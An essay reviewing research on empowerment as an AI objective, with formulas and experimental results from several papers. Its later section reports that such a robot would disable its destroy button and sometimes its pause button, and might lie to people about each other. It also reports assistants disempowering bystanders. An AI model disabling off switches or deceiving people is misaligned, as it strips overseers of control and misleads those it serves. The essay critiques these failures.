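To stop a robot from locking a person out of the house, a designer could give it the final goal of maximising what the person can achieve, instead of what the robot can. This would also address another problem, that an agent that wants power for itself never has a reason to give up any of it to get something else. People want things like holidays, hospitals and grandchildren, so they would use their power, and the designer wouldn't have to tell the machine what the power is for.

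### Replacing Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. It must also obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority, and many of the plots come from conflicts and loopholes in these laws. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes replacing the laws with empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses. The robot protects people by preserving their empowerment and itself by preserving its own. Instead of obeying orders, it lets people's actions influence what it does.

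Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with top-down attempts to define how machines should behave. A robot doesn't need to know what "harm" means to work out that a person with a broken leg can reach fewer places. But it would miss any harm that doesn't affect a person's abilities, such as a brief, mild toothache.

### Cannell's swap

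The boldest case for the idea comes from Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that at least one of four claims must be true:

- Agents with different goals don't converge on seeking power in realistic environments.
- A drive for power isn't useful for building a generally capable AI.
- Such an AI won't learn models of itself and others.
- The difference between an altruistic AI and a selfish one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

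He thinks the first three are hard to believe, which leaves the fourth. A selfish AI predicts possible futures and scores how much power it has in each. An altruistic AI makes the same predictions but scores how much power people have. He concludes that a safe AI needs no detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

Cannell anticipates several criticisms. One is that an agent could easily get a high score by standing in front of a mirror, where everything it does changes what it sees. He answers that the formula should measure control over the state of the world instead of the senses. Another is that some string of characters, typed into the internet today, would give the typist billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, just as some choice of numbers would win next week's lottery. He would count only actions that an agent could realistically work out. He also replies to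 critics in general that a selfish AI would have to solve nearly all the same problems as an altruistic one, so whatever makes the altruistic AI impossible probably makes the selfish one impossible too.

That reply covers the engineering problems the two machines share, but not mistakes about other people. A selfish AI that misjudged its own abilities would soon find out because its plans would fail, whereas an AI that misjudged a person's abilities might never find out, because the person would suffer the consequences.

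Cannell also admits that convergence would make it impossible to tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one by its words and actions alone, since both have reason to gather knowledge and resources first. If his fourth claim is right, the two could share almost all their code, and a small error in specifying whose power to count would turn one into the other.

In an early test of the idea, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues built an assistant that tried to keep as many places as possible within another agent's reach. In a grid world, it opened a door for the other agent and then moved aside so that its partner could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. But when the assistant planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the tunnel. An agent inside a narrow tunnel has few places to go, so the short-sighted assistant preserved its partner's options by keeping its partner out.

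### Helping without guessing

An assistant usually has to infer what someone wants before it can help, and it may guess wrong. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this guesswork in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They compare their assistant to a good parent, who helps a child make choices that matter without prescribing the best outcome.

Their method rewards the assistant for raising the person's effective empowerment, which is how much the person's actual choices influence what happens. The assistant therefore learns to create situations in which the person's actions make a difference. Song and colleagues later measured effective empowerment in language-model agents.

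The researchers tested the new method with simulated people. In one grid world, the person had to reach a goal while the assistant moved blocks around. With two blocks, an earlier empowerment method did as well as the new one. With more blocks, the new method still helped, but the earlier one did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, the new assistant's team scored 91 points on average, compared with 69 for a team with a random assistant and 39 for a team with one that tried to infer the person's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant learned to follow the person's lead. It waited until the person put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full.

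Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. For a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/*e*) × average reward,

where β measures how reliably the person chooses actions that serve their goal, and *e* is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees that the average reward can't fall below a certain level. However, the average covers every goal the person might have, and the proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. It gives no guarantee to someone who has one particular goal, and most people do.

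### Coding assistants that know when to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. The researchers reasoned that a programmer has little power while typing something predictable, because there is little choice about what comes next. They concluded that the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

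The assistant learned how much to suggest from finished programs, each cut off at a random point. A language model estimated how likely the rest of the text was, word by word. Suppose it gave the next three words probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of 0.86, and all three have 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would learn to suggest two words and leave the third to the programmer. This training needs no ratings from people and no information about what the program is for.

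In the simulated tests, Google's Gemma 3 27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It solved 17.6% of them with help from a small Llama model trained in this way, and 7.0% with the best alternative version of the same assistant. Two Qwen models trained with the new method raised the share solved from about 10% to between 17% and 18%.

Eighteen people then tried the trained Llama assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained one more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% from the untrained one, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

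The simulated results are good evidence that an assistant can help more by stopping sooner. The human study is weaker evidence, because it reports what people liked and accepted but not whether they solved more problems. People can like an assistant that does not empower them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with AI assistants have meaningful potential to disempower people, and warned that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines users' power in the long term.

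The method also equates hard-to-predict text with text that matters. Its mathematics shows that choosing a word that is already certain gives the programmer no control over the program, but not that every uncertain word matters. A variable's name can be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. An assistant trained this way might stop and wait for the programmer to choose the name, then fill in a routine security setting that the programmer ought to have thought about.

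### The person standing nearby

All these assistants serve one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how helping one person affects someone else in the same place. They generated five-by-five grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one.

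The researchers compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. They tested the assistants with four sets of abilities, each in 100 worlds. They counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's actions had less influence on the near future than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

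| What the assistant could do | Worlds where the empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander | Worlds where the goal-inferring assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Neither assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with its plans for the user. The empowerment assistant rarely did this. It planned on the basis that the bystander would move at random, so it gained less by freezing them.

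The figures don't show how often assistants would disempower people in an office or a hospital, because the program that generated the worlds boxed the user in at the start so that there would be boxes to move. The comparison with a random assistant also means that failing to help can count as disempowerment. In one world, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was, while a random one would sometimes have moved it by accident. But the two assistants had the same abilities and faced the same worlds, so the gap between 27% and 96% must come from their goals. On this evidence, empowering a user is less dangerous to other people than pursuing the user's goal, but it is still far from safe.

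An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in another 110 worlds. The original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers weighted the two people equally, but point out that nobody knows the right weights.

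### From one goal to a whole population

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that covers everyone affected. They revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives most of the formulas from explicit axioms. Their robot needs a model of the world, a list of goals people might have, and a prediction of how a person with each goal would behave. It never guesses what anyone wants.

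The calculation starts with one person and one possible goal. The person's capability *C* is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the chance that the person will reach the goal, reduced by a discount factor for each step of delay. This chance takes the person's likely mistakes into account, so a door that the person will probably fail to unlock adds little to *C*.

The robot then combines all the person's possible goals into their individual power, measured in bits:

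*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ, summed over all possible goals *g*.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes a reliable chance at a few goals count for more than a slim chance at many. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. In the obedient kitchen with forty dishes, *I* is 5.3 bits, the same as the diner's empowerment. In the kitchen that ignores orders, the diner has a 1/40 chance of getting any given dish. The sum is 40 × (1/40)² = 1/40, so *I* is −5.3 bits. The symmetry between 5.3 and −5.3 is one of their reasons for choosing 2.

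The next formula combines everyone's individual power into an aggregate that gives most weight to the weakest:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), summed over all people.

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula resists inequality. With ξ at 1 and four bits to divide between two people, the aggregate is highest when they share equally:

| First person's power | Second person's power | Aggregate power |
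|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.68 |
| 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |

If two people each have one bit, a choice between two options, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's last choice. This protection weakens as the population grows. With three people and ξ still at 1, the robot would take away one person's last choice if this gave each of the other two more than four options. The 2025 paper lists "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the expected behaviours, but this holds only for humans in aggregate. To protect one person's last choice against the gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the robot's decisions would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person alive.

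To look ahead, the robot adds up future moments. In the simplest version, long-term power is

*L* = −log₂ E[Σ γᵗ 2^(−η*P*ₜ)], summed over future steps *t*.

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, γ is the robot's discount factor, and *P*ₜ is the aggregate at step *t*. When η is positive, a period of very low power lowers the total more than a period of very high power raises it. The robot therefore avoids gambling with people's power, or sacrificing one generation to make the next much more powerful.

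Finally, the robot maximises *L* only softly. It is more likely to choose actions that lead to more long-term power, but it doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this softness because their formula surely misses some aspects of power, and an agent that pushed the score to its limit might destroy whatever the formula leaves out. The drawback is that the robot sometimes knowingly chooses the worse action. With the setting used in the 2025 test, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action as one that scores one bit lower, so when those are its only two options, it chooses the worse one about 3% of the time. With a gap of four bits, this happens about once in a million choices.

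In a test of the 2025 version, a locked door stood between a person and most of a small grid world. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The formulas can therefore produce helpful behaviour, though this world was simple enough for the robot to learn by tabulating the value of each action.

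### Six dishes and one confirmation

Because the measure includes human error, the robot has a reason to limit choice. Suppose each dish on a menu would satisfy a different possible goal, and a diner who wants one of *k* dishes picks it with probability

e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1).

A higher β means a more careful diner. With β at 2, someone choosing between two dishes gets the right one 88% of the time. Adding dishes gives the diner more goals to choose from but makes each choice less reliable. The diner's power peaks at

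*k* ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β and ζ both at 2, this is about 6.4, and the best whole number is 6.

| Dishes on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | The diner's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 40 | 16% | 0.02 bits |

A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer the diner all forty dishes, but by the measure discussed here, that would give the diner hardly more power than a single dish. This fits the common experience that very long menus are hard to choose from. Even with six dishes, though, the diner still gets the wrong one 40% of the time.

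The result depends heavily on how good the robot thinks the diner's judgement is. The best menu has 19 dishes if β is 3, two if β is 1, and only one if β is 0.5. A robot that underestimated someone's judgement would therefore take away their choices while trying to maximise their power, and the person would have fewer chances to show that the robot was wrong.

Human error also gives the robot a reason to check its orders. Suppose a person wants either A or B done, makes a mistake 10% of the time at each step, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's capability is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. If the robot asks for one confirmation, and starts again whenever the answer doesn't match the order, the capability rises to 0.964. With a second confirmation it falls to 0.958, because the extra delay lowers it more than the extra accuracy raises it. One confirmation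 is therefore best, and it cuts the chance of doing the wrong thing from 10% to about 1.2%. If the person made mistakes only 1% of the time, the robot would do best to obey at once.

The robot also has a reason to tell people in advance how it will respond to them, since people who can predict its responses can use it to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham prove that when a robot that can make binding commitments interacts with one perfectly rational person, committing to its best plan is never worse than keeping the plan open. An agent that valued its own options would be reluctant to bind itself this way.

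### What the designers concede

The robot's handling of its own off switch is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham give it a pause button and a destroy button, and let it disable either one. A working button gives people an extra choice, which is a reason to leave it working. But pressing it removes the robot's help, permanently in the case of the destroy button. For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It leaves the destroy button working only if it estimates that people are very unlikely to use it.

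A robot that maximises human power might still disable its pause button. In one calculation, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the robot leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. A more helpful robot would tolerate fewer pauses, because each pause would deprive the person of more power. This is a serious weakness, since people most need to be able to stop the machines they most depend on, and a robot that overestimated its usefulness would be the hardest to stop.

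Heitzig and Potham also concede that the robot might deceive people about each other. Suppose everyone in a village would keep the shared well clean only if they believed that nearly everyone else already did. The robot could increase everyone's power by telling them so, even if this was false. It might also gain more power than the people it serves. For example, if it did research and shared all its findings, it might still be the only one able to understand and use some of them.

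They note that such things would happen only when this increased aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether such things are undesirable. This is a weak defence, because it relies on the measure being right in the cases where people would most want to check it. Villagers who have learned to trust a lying robot would find it hard to notice when the robot's model of the world is wrong.

They suggest some remedies. A penalty for false beliefs would discourage the robot from lying about what other people will do. The robot could also plan as if it might break down, or turn against human power, at any moment, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much. Above all, they ask independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

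### Children, monks and millionaires

People want many things that reduce their power. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who decide to have a child and then have far fewer places to go on holiday. If 32 destinations suit them without a baby and only four with one, this measure of their power falls from 5 bits to 2. Nobody wants an assistant that tries to prevent the birth to avoid that loss of power.

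Cannell accepts that empowerment can't explain sexual attraction or love of family, which is why his title includes the word "almost". But he argues that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change as people live longer and alter their own minds, so building today's versions of them into a machine could be disastrous. That is a fair argument against fixing human values permanently, but it doesn't give a couple who want a baby any reason to accept an assistant that counts the baby as a loss.

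A better reply is that being able to choose whether to have a child is itself a kind of power. An assistant that valued this power would help remove medical and financial obstacles and then leave the decision to the couple. Heitzig and Potham make a similar point about orders. Their robot eventually obeys because the person couldn't attain the goal if it never did.

However, the confirmation example assumes a robot that cares only about a person's current power. A patient robot also cares about what the person will be able to do later, and Heitzig and Potham expect it to ask for confirmation more often. It has the most reason to delay choices that close off many options for a long time, such as marriage, parenthood and religious vows. People also least want a machine to keep asking whether they are sure about these choices.

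The measure also doesn't depend on what people do with their power. A miserable millionaire would score higher than a contented monk, and a person who could do anything but did nothing would get the highest possible score. This matters less than it would if the AI kept the power for itself, because most people use the power they have. But an assistant with this goal would have no reason to care whether someone was happy unless unhappiness made them less capable.

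### Power to do harm

Someone who gains power may use it to hurt others, and the assistants that serve a single user have no protection against this. Myers and colleagues also warn that reversing one sign in their formula would produce a machine that minimised a chosen person's power, which somebody might use against political opponents.

An aggregate over everyone does better, because a victim's loss counts too. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to hand over dangerous means only if it thinks the person will most probably not cause harm with them, and to be more careful when other people are at risk. How careful it is depends on the numbers. Suppose two people have 5 bits of power each, so each can attain 32 goals. A gift would double the number of goals one of them can attain, but it might lead to the death of the other, reducing that person's power to zero. If ξ and η are both 1 and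 the robot looks only at the next moment, it gives the gift if the chance of a death is below about 1.6%.

That is an alarming amount of risk to accept. But if each person can attain about a million goals, the limit falls to about one in two million, even though the gift and the danger are the same. The only difference is how finely someone has divided up people's goals. An engineer could therefore make the robot reckless or extremely cautious without discussing how much a life is worth.

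Some harms don't reduce anyone's power. If a person uses a new ability to humiliate a neighbour, or to torment animals whose power isn't counted, the measured total may not fall. Excluding cruel goals from the measure would stop the robot from counting cruelty as a useful ability, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to prevent cruelty.

### Who is on the list?

Yang and colleagues had to decide how much a bystander matters compared with the user. For a personal assistant, the company that sells it will probably make that decision, and its paying customer is the user. The axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* treat everyone alike, but someone still has to decide who is included. The paper lists as likely difficulties the question of who counts as human and population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be.

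The second difficulty is that adding a person lowers aggregate power, because each person adds a positive term to the sum inside the formula, and a larger sum means a lower aggregate. Two people with 2 bits of power each have an aggregate of 1, but if a third person with 2 bits joins them, it falls to 0.42, although nobody has lost any power. If the sum included everyone alive at the time, the robot would count every birth as a loss and every death as a gain.

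Heitzig and Potham avoid this by working with a fixed set of people. A designer could do the same in practice by keeping the dead on the list with zero bits, so that killing someone always lowered the total, and by leaving out anyone not yet born. But the robot's goal would then give it no reason to leave anything for people born later.
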